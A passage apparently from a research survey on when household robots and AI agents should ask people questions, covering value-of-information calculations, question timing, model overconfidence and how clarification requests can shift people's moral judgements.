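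- Acting: (1 − p) − p × L
- Asking first: (1 − p) − 0.2
- Holding off: 0

The value of asking assumes that the resident answers correctly, so the robot vacuums only if it may.

For the empty kitchen, p is 0.10. If the penalty for a violation, L, is 1, acting is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and asking is worth 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so the robot should start cleaning. If L is 10, acting is worth 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 and asking is still worth 0.70, so the robot should ask. Acting and asking are worth the same when L is 2.

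The value of information is how much the answer is expected to improve the robot's decisions, before subtracting the penalty for asking. The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the idea in 1966. An answer has value only if it could change what the robot does. If the robot would otherwise vacuum, a "no" prevents a violation, which avoids an average loss of p × L. If it would otherwise hold off, a "yes" lets it do the work, which gains 1 − p on average. The value of the answer is the smaller of these two amounts, and the robot should ask if that is more than 0.2, the penalty for asking.

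| Situation | Chance that the norm forbids it | Acting (L = 1) | Acting (L = 10) | Asking | Value of the answer (L = 1) | Value of the answer (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty study | 0.50 | 0.00 | −4.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kitchen, someone working | 0.40 | 0.20 | −3.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Empty kitchen | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When the penalty for a violation is 1, the three questions rank in the same order by value as by expected information gain. Raising the penalty to 10 reverses the order. The question about the empty kitchen still has the lowest expected information gain, but it is now the most valuable, because without an answer the robot would leave the kitchen dirty even though it is almost certainly allowed to clean it.

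The harm, L, also differs between situations. Noise beside a video call does more harm than noise in an empty kitchen, so the robot could reasonably ask before cleaning near the call but clean the kitchen without asking.

Wrong answers make asking less valuable. If the resident answers wrongly 5% of the time, asking about the empty kitchen is worth 0.61 instead of 0.70 when L, the loss from a violation, is 10. If L were more than about 170, there would be no point in asking, because the robot should stay out even after a "yes" in case the answer was a mistake.

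### Learning by acting

These calculations cover a single job, but a norm lasts, so the robot can reuse an answer about the empty kitchen whenever it cleans. It can also learn the same thing by acting, because someone may object if it breaks the norm.

Suppose the robot vacuums the empty kitchen every day until somebody objects, and each violation draws an objection with probability q. If the norm forbids vacuuming there, the robot will commit 1/q violations on average by the time somebody objects. The chance that the norm forbids it is 0.10, so the expected loss over many jobs is 0.1 × L/q, where L is the loss from each violation. Asking at the start incurs a single loss of 0.2.

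| Chance that a violation draws an objection (q) | Expected loss from acting (L = 1) | Expected loss from acting (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

If the loss from a violation (L) is 1, the robot loses less by learning from its actions than by asking, as long as people object to more than half of the violations. If L is 10, it loses less by asking, however attentive people are. When nobody is ever there to object, the total loss from acting grows by 0.1 × L with every run, so even at L = 1, a question has prevented at least as much loss as it caused by the third run.

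The people who supervised a robot arm in the shape-sorting experiment described earlier had a q of about 0.89 to 0.97. A robot vacuum in an empty kitchen can't count on a q that high. This doesn't matter for some norms, such as those about noise, because nobody is there to be disturbed. But if the resident has left a half-finished jigsaw on the kitchen floor, the robot can damage it hours before anyone sees.

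The robot also has to interpret silence correctly. If q, the chance that someone objects when the robot breaks the norm, is 0.25 and ten runs pass without an objection, the chance that the norm forbids vacuuming there falls from 10% to 0.6%. If q is zero, it is still 10% after a thousand runs. After a few runs in an empty flat, a robot that assumes people always object will be almost certain that it may vacuum there, even though it has no evidence. The robot should also ignore silence after a failed run, such as when the vacuum gets stuck on the kitchen step. CRAFT similarly records no verdict when a movement fails, so that it doesn't treat a mechanical problem as a broken rule.

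Nobody objects when the robot holds off, so when L is 10, a robot that can't ask will stay out of the empty kitchen indefinitely and give up work worth 0.90 on average each time. Over a month of daily runs, it loses 27, and a single question with a penalty of 0.2 would probably have prevented that loss.

### The price of a question after a failure

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, applied the same reasoning to a simulated robot arm that had just failed at a task. The arm could try a repair based on its own diagnosis or first ask what had gone wrong, and a program answered in place of a person. The study covered mechanical failures, not norms. Pathak and Krishna caused every failure themselves, for example by weakening the arm's grip or hiding the object it was looking for, so they always knew the right diagnosis.

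They measured costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1. A wrong one costs 10, and the arm must then pay 1 for the correct repair. A question costs 3. The program names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After a useless answer, the arm falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

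cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

cost of asking = 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same expected loss when p, the probability that the arm's diagnosis is right, is about 0.59. Below that, the arm should ask. At p = 0.4, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At p = 0.8, it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking.

| Cost of a question | Ask if the chance of a correct diagnosis is below |
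|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | never ask |

The arm has only one threshold because it can't leave the job undone, while the vacuum has two because it can choose not to clean. With L at 10, the vacuum should clean without asking if the chance of a violation is below 2%, stay out without asking if it is above 80%, and ask in between.

Pathak and Krishna then gave this choice to six openly available AI models that can interpret images, and none properly accounted for the penalty for asking. The two they examined most closely diagnosed grasping failures correctly from camera images about 32% of the time. At that accuracy, the best fixed policy is to ask when the penalty is below about 5.3 and otherwise to act. When told the penalties, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, however high the penalty for asking. InternVL3 asked in 97% of cases at the lowest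 penalty and 77% at the highest. Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases.

A model that ignores the penalty for asking can still appear to choose well at some penalty levels. When each question carried a penalty of 3, Cosmos3-Nano's total penalty averaged 5.43 per grasping failure, about the same as the best policy's. When the penalty was 10, it kept asking and its average rose to 13.00, compared with 7.80 for always acting. Llama instead asked too little when the penalty for questions was lowest, which increased its total by as much as 5.05 per failure.

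Telling the models the rule didn't solve this, because they still had to estimate their own chance of being right. Cosmos-Reason2 reported a confidence of 100 on every grasping failure, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. When the researchers told it to ask only if its chance of being right was below the threshold, it asked in 11% of cases, although asking was the better choice. All six models are small by current standards, and larger ones may estimate their chance of being right more accurately.

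Pathak and Krishna recommend measuring a robot's accuracy on staged failures before people start using it, and using that figure instead of the model's stated confidence to decide when to ask. The makers of a norm-learning robot could similarly compare its predictions with what households later said. About one in ten of the cases it gave a 10% chance of a violation should have turned out to be forbidden.

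A robot also has to understand the answer. The scripted replies normally used the same words as the list of possible causes. When the researchers reworded them to sound more like a bystander's remark, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy after asking fell from 0.79 to 0.54 and Cosmos3-Nano's from 0.77 to 0.48. Two other models' accuracy fell much less. These formulas greatly overestimate how much a question helps a robot that misunderstands half of what people tell it.

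Sometimes the robot can find the answer without asking. A simple program could identify the cause of a grasping failure with 99% accuracy from the arm's force sensors, compared with 55% at best from its camera. Reading the sensors carried a penalty of only 0.5, so for four of the six models this was the best choice once the penalty for a question was 6 or more. The vacuum can similarly use its sensors to detect whether someone is in the kitchen, which may save it a question, but it can't use them to find out whether that person would mind.

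### Simpler rules for when to ask

To calculate the value of information, a robot needs estimates of L and of the asking cost, and it may not have them. Several systems use a simpler trigger for asking.

CRAFT uses an uncertainty band. The robot finds the action most likely to be acceptable and asks a question when that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. It acts if the probability is higher and holds off if it is lower. With this rule, the vacuum would ask about the empty study (0.50) and the occupied kitchen (0.60). It would clean the empty kitchen (0.90) without asking, even if a violation there carried a penalty of 10.

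The value-of-information rule gives exactly this band if the penalty is 1 for a violation and 0.25 for a question. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for a question at 0.5 in their simulations. At that level, asking about one action in one job could never have a net benefit, because the answer is worth at most 0.5. CRAFT's questions can still have a net benefit because the simulated person judges every available action, and the robot can use those judgments in later jobs. The researchers ran one study with a much larger penalty for harm, but it failed their own validity check, so there is no reliable evidence of how the band performs when violations are serious.

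An older system, KnowNo (2023), used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when a robot controlled by a language model should ask for help. The model scores several possible next actions. Beforehand, the designers test it on situations where they know the right action, and set a cut-off low enough that the right action scores above it in, say, 90% of them. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that scores above the cut-off. It acts if only one is left and asks for help if there are several.

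Setting the cut-off from test situations guarantees how often the right action will be among those the robot keeps, as long as new situations resemble the test ones. Pathak and Krishna point out that this doesn't minimise the harm from mistakes, because the cut-off is the same for a spilled drink and a misplaced spoon. Designers can set a stricter target where mistakes are serious, but a single household provides few situations to test on.

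Both rules ignore how recently the robot last asked. The cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* takes this into account through its interruption penalty, which falls in a straight line to a minimum:

cost now = highest cost − (highest cost − lowest cost) × (time since last question ÷ time to reach the minimum)

The robot asks when its entropy exceeds this cost multiplied by the logarithm of the number of possible goals. Equivalently, it asks when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum possible, exceeds the cost. The vacuum's 1.85 bits are 92% of the 2-bit maximum for four candidates. If the cost fell from 1.0 to 0.4 in the hour after a question, the vacuum would have to wait about eight minutes before asking another. Once the resident had told it that it may clean the empty study, its uncertainty would be 62% of the maximum,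 and the wait would be 38 minutes.

In simulated cooking sessions where the person's recipe averaged about 23 steps, the robot asked an average of 1.94 questions. The rule spaces questions out, but it treats uncertainty about a harmless detail the same as uncertainty about a serious mistake. The decline in the penalty for asking is also a design choice, not a measurement of how quickly people's patience recovers.

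Designers can instead set a firm limit on how many questions a robot may ask. In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot a daily question budget while it helped simulated people from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. At each hourly step, the robot could ask what the person was trying to do, what help they needed, or both. Once it had used up its questions, it had to act on its best guess. The robot always had access to the number of questions left, so it could learn to save some for later.

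In the main version of the system, the robot learned from rewards when to ask. It gained 1 point for correctly acting without asking and lost 1 for doing so wrongly. A necessary question earned 1 point minus the penalty for asking, and an unnecessary one lost the penalty. Another version asked when a trained classifier gave asking a probability above the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for an error. For the vacuum, that ratio is 0.2/L, the same as the lower of its two thresholds. Both versions often asked more at first and less as they learned about the person. A language model given only instructions and two examples tended to keep asking throughout.

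A budget protects people from a robot that greatly underestimates the burden of asking. But it counts every question equally, so a vacuum with three questions a day could use them all on rugs before lunch and have none left when someone starts a call at 3 p.m. A robot with a budget should therefore ask only if the answer is worth more than it expects to gain by saving the question. With one question left and L at 10, the vacuum should save that question for the empty kitchen, where the answer is worth 0.90, even if it reaches the empty study first.

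### When to put the question

The vacuum could ask immediately after the correction, just before it next does something doubtful, or during a break in the resident's work.

If the robot asks immediately, the resident is still there, and both know what "here" refers to. The answer can also guide every later job. But the robot doesn't yet know which situations will come up, so it may ask about an occupied kitchen that it won't encounter for weeks.

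If the robot waits until just before an action it is unsure about, it can ask exactly what it needs to find out about a concrete case. But the resident may be out by then. If she is in the kitchen on a call, asking whether the noise would disturb her interrupts the call too.

Waiting for a break makes the question less disruptive but delays the work. Suppose the penalty is 0.6 for interrupting the resident during a call, 0.2 for asking her at lunch, and 0.1 for leaving the empty kitchen dirty until then. With L at 10, asking now is worth 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and waiting is worth 0.90 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.60. The robot should wait, as long as it stays out of the kitchen in the meantime.

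The best measurements of how timing changes the value of an answer come from software agents, not robots. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 office, coding and tool-use tasks. They supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its expected actions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

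Information about the goal lost its value fastest. In one set of tasks, agents solved 78% when they learned the goal after 10% of their actions, compared with 80% when they knew it from the start. They solved 50% when they learned it after 30% of their actions, and 39% when they learned it after 70%, which was no better than never learning it (40%). Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway through.

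Missing rules and limits are the closest equivalent to norms. Agents solved 81% of the coding tasks when they learned the rule early, 68% when they learned it after 90% of their actions, and 56% when they never learned it. These results contradict the warning in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Another set of tasks showed no clear effect, because even knowing the rule from the start didn't help there.

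Their explanation is that an answer can't improve work the agent has already done and can't undo. Likewise, learning that the kitchen is off limits doesn't help the vacuum with its current job if it has already vacuumed up the jigsaw. But each of these software tasks was separate, whereas a norm also applies to later jobs. These figures therefore understate how useful a late answer is to a household robot.

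The agents often asked late or not at all when left to decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three are now old models.

A robot can do other work while it waits for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, built a mathematical model of software agents that share one busy person. Each agent can look for missing information itself, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. They proved that having other work can make it better for an agent to ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits, whereas an agent with nothing else to do might as well search first. In one of their examples, the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work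 was added.

The vacuum could use the same approach. If it has to clean the hall before the kitchen, it should send its question about the kitchen to the resident's phone before it starts on the hall. She can then answer when it suits her.

The robot could also withdraw the question if it no longer needs an answer, for instance because another resident has told it to go ahead. In the model, this option lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55 in one example. It also made the agent ask sooner, so the person was more likely to have to answer, and a count of questions alone would make the option look like a disadvantage.

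When several agents have questions waiting, the order in which a person answers them also matters. Wang and colleagues proved that no priority score based on each task alone can always pick the best question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent can probably find the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent probably can't. With only these two waiting, the person should answer A first. Once they add task C, which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first and let A's agent search, since A will probably leave the queue without the person's help. A home with a vacuum, a kitchen robot and a phone assistant could have the same problem if each device decided separately how urgent its question was. The model assumes that answers are always correct and that one controller manages all the agents, but devices from different manufacturers rarely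 share a controller.

### Robots that are confident and wrong

Overconfidence undermines triggers based on uncertainty just as it undermines expected information gain.

Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that had to put a bowl on one of two plates. For the first six jobs, the unstated rule was to use the white plate. From the seventh job on, the rule was to use the blue one, and nobody told the robot about the change.

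The robot asked once, on the first job. It then correctly chose the white plate on all five early jobs it completed. After the change, it kept choosing white and made three wrong placements. It received an unfavourable verdict each time, but its confidence fell only to about 0.84. This was still above the 0.75 upper limit of its uncertainty band, so it did not ask again. In the other three jobs after the change, it failed to locate the bowl and got no feedback. This was a single sequence of 12 jobs, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

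The same updating rule can produce a similar delay in the vacuum. Suppose it has cleaned the empty kitchen for months with the resident's approval, and then the norm changes. With CRAFT's settings, its confidence that it may clean there is still 99.6% after the first objection, 93% after the second, and 40% after the third. Only the last of these falls within CRAFT's uncertainty band, so the vacuum would break the new norm three times before it asked.

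A robot that used the value of information would ask after the second objection if L were 10, because a 7% chance of a violation is well above its 2% threshold. If L were 1, it would also wait for the third. Considering the stakes therefore helps, but only after the robot has begun to doubt.

In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, asking questions after errors did not help the robot recover from a change of rule, and neither did asking after verdicts that contradicted earlier ones in the same situation. People might still expect the robot to ask when an objection comes as a surprise, since a person who hears an unexpected "no" would normally ask what had changed.

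A robot gets no objections when nobody is around, so it may need to check from time to time that a permission still holds, however confident it is. Suppose a permission is withdrawn once in every 1,000 jobs on average, a violation does 1 unit of harm, a question does 0.2, and no violation ever draws an objection. If the robot asks every n jobs, its questions do 0.2/n units of harm per job. A change goes unnoticed for n/2 jobs on average, which adds n/2,000 units per job. The total is lowest when n is 20, so a vacuum that runs daily should ask about every three weeks whether it may still clean the empty kitchen. If people object to half of all violations, the robot will usually discover a change within two or three runs, and regular checks do more harm than they prevent.

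## What a question tells the person who hears it

When the vacuum asks whether it may still clean the empty kitchen, the resident can also infer that it isn't sure and would presumably start cleaning if she said yes. That is harmless when the question is about vacuuming, but a robot can also ask about things it should never do.

Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of a person who orders a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students. The robot asks, "Do you mean Alice or Bob?" The person says Alice, and the robot refuses because punching her is forbidden. But its question has already given the impression that it would punch one of them, and its refusal doesn't rule out punching Bob.

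The robot makes this mistake because dialogue software typically generates a question as soon as it detects an ambiguous phrase, before the robot has checked whether it may carry out the order. Jackson and Williams explain the listener's reaction with philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. People assume that a cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant and necessary. A robot that was going to refuse wouldn't need to know which student the person meant, so asking suggests that the robot is prepared to obey.

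### Experiments with forbidden actions

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) asked 47 people to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. The participants then imagined telling it, "Destroy the computer," and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. They answered three questions on a seven-point scale before and after reading this exchange.

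| Question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Would the robot think it permissible to destroy a computer? | 3.13 | 4.62 |
| Would the robot obey an order to do so? | 4.15 | 5.17 |
| Is it permissible for the robot to do so? | 2.38 | 3.83 |

The last row is the most worrying because people's own judgement of the act became more lenient, though on average they still leaned slightly towards calling it impermissible. But everyone read the same exchange, so the ratings might have risen after any clarification question, or because people answered the same questions twice.

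*Robot: Asker of Questions and Changer of Norms?* (Jackson and Williams, 2018) added a comparison group. Of 60 new participants, about half read the "destroy" exchange and the rest read one in which the person said, "Inspect the computer." Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. It was about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for people's own view.

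Jackson and Williams then repeated the comparison with videos of a real Pepper robot (*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, 2019). Fifty-eight people watched a person tell Pepper either to inspect a computer or to knock it over, and Pepper asked which computer they meant. Ratings rose more in the "knock over" group by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The difference was 1.04 standard deviations for the robot's supposed view (95% credible interval 0.45 to 1.61) and 1.03 for people's own view (0.49 to 1.60). These participants only watched, yet their ratings shifted about as much as those of people who had imagined giving the order themselves. A robot's question might therefore also affect household members who overhear it.

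The video experiment doesn't prove that the question caused the shift. The "knock over" group also heard a person give a bad order, which might by itself have made the act seem more acceptable. It is also unclear whether people came to care less about damaging equipment or inferred that these particular computers were unimportant or already broken. In the second case, they would hold the general norm as strongly as before but would have changed their minds about where it applies.

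### Checking what is permissible before asking

Jackson and Williams's solution is for the robot to check every interpretation of an ambiguous order before it replies. They built this into DIARC, a software architecture for robots that can both ask for clarification and reason about forbidden actions. The robot follows these steps:

1. It lists the possible interpretations, such as "get the plastic vase" and "get the fragile vase".
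2. It simulates each one in a temporary copy of its model of the world. It rejects an interpretation that involves a forbidden action, leads to a forbidden state or is impossible, and records the reason.
3. If several interpretations remain, it asks about those and leaves out the rest.
4. If one remains, it announces that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts.
5. If none remain, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

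In Jackson and Williams's demonstration, the robot may fetch either of two notebooks but may not destroy anything. If someone says, "Get the notebook," it asks whether they mean the green or the red one. If someone says, "Destroy the notebook," it says it can't destroy either because destroying is forbidden. It may not pick up the fragile vase, so when someone says, "Get the vase," it fetches the plastic one and explains why. Starting without confirmation saves time but could be a mistake if the person meant a third vase that the robot can't see. Jackson and Williams suggest asking for confirmation where a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

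In an evaluation of the method, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, an office worker asks Pepper to steal "the cash box". In one, Pepper asks whether he means the green or the red one. In the other, it uses the new method and says it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden.

| What people rated | Result with the new method | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the robot would think the theft permissible | Less permissible | 12,924 |
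| Whether the theft is permissible | Less permissible | 18.7 |
| Whether the robot's reply was appropriate | More appropriate | 7,691 |
| How intelligent the robot seemed | More intelligent | 798 |

The order was the same in both videos, so the robot's reply must have caused the difference. But in the new reply, the robot explicitly refuses and reminds viewers of the norm. The question may have weakened the norm, or the refusal may have strengthened it. To find out, researchers would need a third video in which the person gives the order and the robot doesn't reply. The video with the question also ends before Pepper could refuse. Jackson and Williams expect that a later refusal would reduce the difference but not remove it.

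All four experiments came from the same laboratory. The participants were American crowdworkers who rated hypothetical or filmed events within minutes. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication, and none of the experiments measured whether people behaved differently afterwards.

Refusing can also cause problems. Jackson and Williams cite earlier work in which people liked a robot less when its refusal was too harsh for the offence. A robot can soften a refusal by offering an alternative. *When Robots Say No*, a 2025 benchmark, includes an example of a robot that won't lift an overloaded crate but offers to fetch a dolly.

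### What a scope question might suggest

None of these experiments involved scope questions, so the following example is reasoning rather than an experimental result. Suppose a robot that files paperwork starts to read a letter in the study, and the resident says, "Don't read letters in here." The robot asks, "May I read letters in the other rooms?" She may conclude that the robot sees nothing wrong with reading her letters and took her objection to be a rule about the study. A child who overhears might conclude that it is fine to read the letters in the kitchen.

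Asking "May I?" probably implies less strongly that the robot will act than the questions in the experiments did. Asking which of two computers to knock over assumes that the robot will knock one over, whereas "May I?" lets the listener refuse. People also don't generally think vacuuming is wrong in itself, so "May I vacuum the kitchen now?" needs no special care.

The robot can't solve this problem just by running Jackson and Williams's check, because the check requires knowing what is forbidden, which is what the robot is trying to find out. But it can use its probabilities. If it thinks that reading letters elsewhere is probably forbidden, it can say that it will leave them alone and ask only about exceptions. If it doesn't need to read any letters to do its job, it shouldn't raise the subject, no matter how informative the answer would be.

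Expected information gain doesn't help with the wording. "May I read letters in the other rooms?" and "Should I leave letters alone in the other rooms?" divide the candidate scopes in the same way, with yes and no reversed, so they have equal gains if people answer them equally accurately. But they could make very different impressions:

| Wording | What the resident may infer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
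| "May I read letters in the other rooms?" | The robot would read them and sees nothing wrong with it | May make reading them seem more acceptable |
| "Should I leave letters alone in every room?" | The robot expects a broad rule | She may say yes and forget the bills she wants filed |
| "When does that apply?" | Little about what the robot expects | Takes more thought to answer |
| "I'll leave all letters alone unless you tell me otherwise. Are there any I should read?" | The robot will hold off everywhere for now | Longer, and the robot must keep its word |

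A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) draws a similar distinction between open questions, which don't hint at a preferred answer, and yes/no questions, which can convey an opinion to varying degrees. The second wording in the table leans towards a ban, but Hu and colleagues' instructions for smart glasses rule out suggesting an unconfirmed answer. Leaning towards a ban seems acceptable for letters, because an unfiled bill does less harm than a breach of privacy. The last of the four wordings is best when the action would be seriously wrong, because it makes the robot's intention clear before the question and still lets the resident name exceptions.

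Jackson and Williams suggest that a robot given an immoral order ask a question that draws attention to the norm, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" They hadn't tested this wording. It would work better as a response to an order than to a correction, since a resident who has just objected to the robot reading her letters would find "Do you really want me to read the others?" bizarre.

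People also try to work out why someone is asking. In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025), participants read yes/no questions about whether something was available and suggested what the asker might want. Only 35% of their suggestions were simply about getting the item mentioned. Another 42% were more specific, such as getting it for a friend, and 17% concerned more general information. A resident may likewise wonder why the robot is asking about her letters, so the robot should give its reason: "I'm asking because I file the bills."

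Robots controlled by language models can ask about much more serious matters. In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a robot called Clara has instructions to ask people whether it may manipulate someone for their own good, for instance to get them to take medicine. The study was about conversational timing, so it doesn't show what people inferred from such questions. If they react as Jackson and Williams's participants did, some may think the robot is open to manipulating patients.

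### Questions as a window into what the robot knows

Questions can also give people an accurate picture of the robot's learning, which helps them decide what to teach next. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tried this in a pilot study with Simon, the humanoid robot that later asked about pouring cereal. Nine people taught Simon to recognise pairs of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" made of a small circle above a large one.

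Simon couldn't speak, so it used gestures to ask seven of the nine people its questions. It pointed at one of the two shapes, looked towards a group of possible replacements and lit up its ears in the colour it wanted. Five of the seven didn't realise these were questions. One interpretation was that red ears meant anger.

| Group | People | Average accuracy of what Simon learned | Average teaching time |
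|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Saw the gestures but misunderstood them | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

Unclear questions may be worse than none, though the groups were far too small for firm conclusions. People who saw no gestures worked through the shapes systematically, while those who misunderstood the gestures seemed to rely on the robot to keep track. In the group that misunderstood, 30% of examples taught the robot nothing new, compared with 16% in the group that saw no gestures.

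For all but one participant, confidence was unrelated to what the robot, Simon, had learned. The exception followed Simon's questions throughout and was correctly confident that it had learned everything, but even he became sceptical when it stopped asking, and he tested it repeatedly. A vacuum should therefore say what it has concluded when it stops asking questions, because the resident can't tell from its silence whether it understood or gave up.

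In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) developed a way to choose questions that help the robot learn and also show the person what it has learned. Their robot arm learns preferences, not norms, by showing two movements and asking which is better. Suppose it already knows that it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question for the robot might compare a low movement that stacks the dishes with a high one that doesn't. The person would then wrongly conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

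In their model, a listener assumes that the robot is sure about whatever the two options have in common and unsure about whatever differs. For each feature, such as height, the listener compares the average and spread across the two options with what a robot in a given state of knowledge would do:

likelihood of the question ∝ e^(−d²)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of numbers. Suppose the robot would always stack the dishes exactly (average error 0, spread 0) and would carry them at an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A question with heights of 0.2 and 0.8, in which both movements stack correctly, matches perfectly, so d² is 0. If one movement instead misses the stack by 1, the average and spread of the stacking error are both 0.5. Then d² is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the likelihood is multiplied by 0.61. After three such questions it is 0.22, so the listener will probably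 believe that the robot knows less than it does.

The robot chooses the question with the highest total score:

score = expected information gain + λ × the listener's probability for what the robot has actually learned

The designer sets λ, and the researchers recommend starting at 1. At zero, the robot chooses questions based only on what it will learn. At very high values, it chooses them based only on what the person will infer, and may ask questions whose answers are useless to it. The researchers proved that if the person's preferences stay fixed and the answers are consistent, the robot's information gain shrinks towards zero over time, so later questions mainly show the person what the robot has learned.

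In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to be revealing to the listener, and correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about. In simulations, listeners learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen only to inform the robot than from random ones. Choosing questions with a score that combined both aims let the robot learn just as quickly while keeping the listener informed. However, the simulated listeners followed the researchers' own model, so the in-person studies are better evidence.

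Ten people taught a real robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions each time. They rated the combined questions as easier and more revealing than purely informative ones, but found no significant difference in how well the robot had learned. Ten other people did a follow-up with two tasks. In one, the researchers secretly kept the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined questions, people recognised that it had learned everything except the cup, but with purely informative questions they were unsure about all of it. In the other task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. People generally stopped after about six combined questions, but they answered all twelve purely informative ones without ever deciding it was ready.

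The vacuum can do the same thing in words: "I know not to vacuum in here while you're working. Does that go for the kitchen too?" The resident learns from the first sentence what she doesn't need to repeat. She also gets a chance to say, "Actually, it's only when I'm on a call," which would reveal a norm missing from the robot's list.

What a person needs to hear from a robot depends on what they already believe about it. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) describe a learner that keeps track of what its teacher probably thinks it knows. It can say that it knows one rule, is unsure about another, or understands what the teacher is trying to convey but hasn't ruled out an alternative.

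This is particularly useful when several people teach the same robot, because each of them misses some of the lessons. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Before each lesson, the robot either said nothing, showed a summary of what it had learned, or showed whatever would best correct the person's probable misconceptions. It showed both the summaries and the corrections as pairs of table settings, and marked the setting it judged to be better.

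The robot's final knowledge was most accurate with targeted statements, but the advantage was small: 0.30 standard deviations over silence and 0.24 over summaries. When the researchers counted only the improvement from participants' own lessons, targeted statements still did better than silence, but their advantage over summaries fell to 0.07 and was not statistically significant. For a vacuum with two or three norms to report, a plain summary may therefore do nearly as well: "Your flatmate has told me to stay out of the kitchen during calls. Is it the same in here?"

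## How much questioning people accept

The earlier calculations gave every question the same penalty, 0.2, but some questions burden people much more than others. A question may be hard to answer, interrupt what someone is doing, repeat an earlier question or seem irrelevant. Even easy questions become a burden when there are many of them, and a robot that asks a lot can make people feel they have lost control of the conversation. Researchers have measured some of these burdens with real people, although their robots were mainly learning about objects rather than norms.

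### Who decides when the robot asks

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) had 24 people teach concepts to Simon, the humanoid robot whose gestures had confused people in the pilot study. Simon could now speak. One concept was a "house", which meant a pink triangle above a square. The teacher arranged two paper shapes and told Simon whether they made a house, or tested Simon by asking. Each person taught in four modes:

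- No questions: Simon only took in examples and answered the teacher's tests.
- Questions every turn: after each example, Simon asked for another, as in "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?"
- Occasional questions: Simon asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible examples would have taught it nothing.
- Questions by invitation: Simon asked only when the teacher said, "Do you have any questions?"

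Simon learned more accurately, and from fewer examples, when it could ask questions. The three questioning modes did not differ significantly. Without questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught the concept exactly. Questions didn't save a significant amount of time because people underestimated how much Simon had learned and kept teaching after it had finished learning. The comparison with no questions is imperfect, since everyone taught in that mode first, when they had the least practice, and people taught a different concept in each mode.

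Participants preferred all three questioning modes to the mode without questions, which one person called "very dull". *Active Learning Improves the Teacher's Experience* (Reynaud, Ribeiro and Martins de Matos, 2022) also reports that people had a better experience when a system learning the meanings of words chose what to ask.

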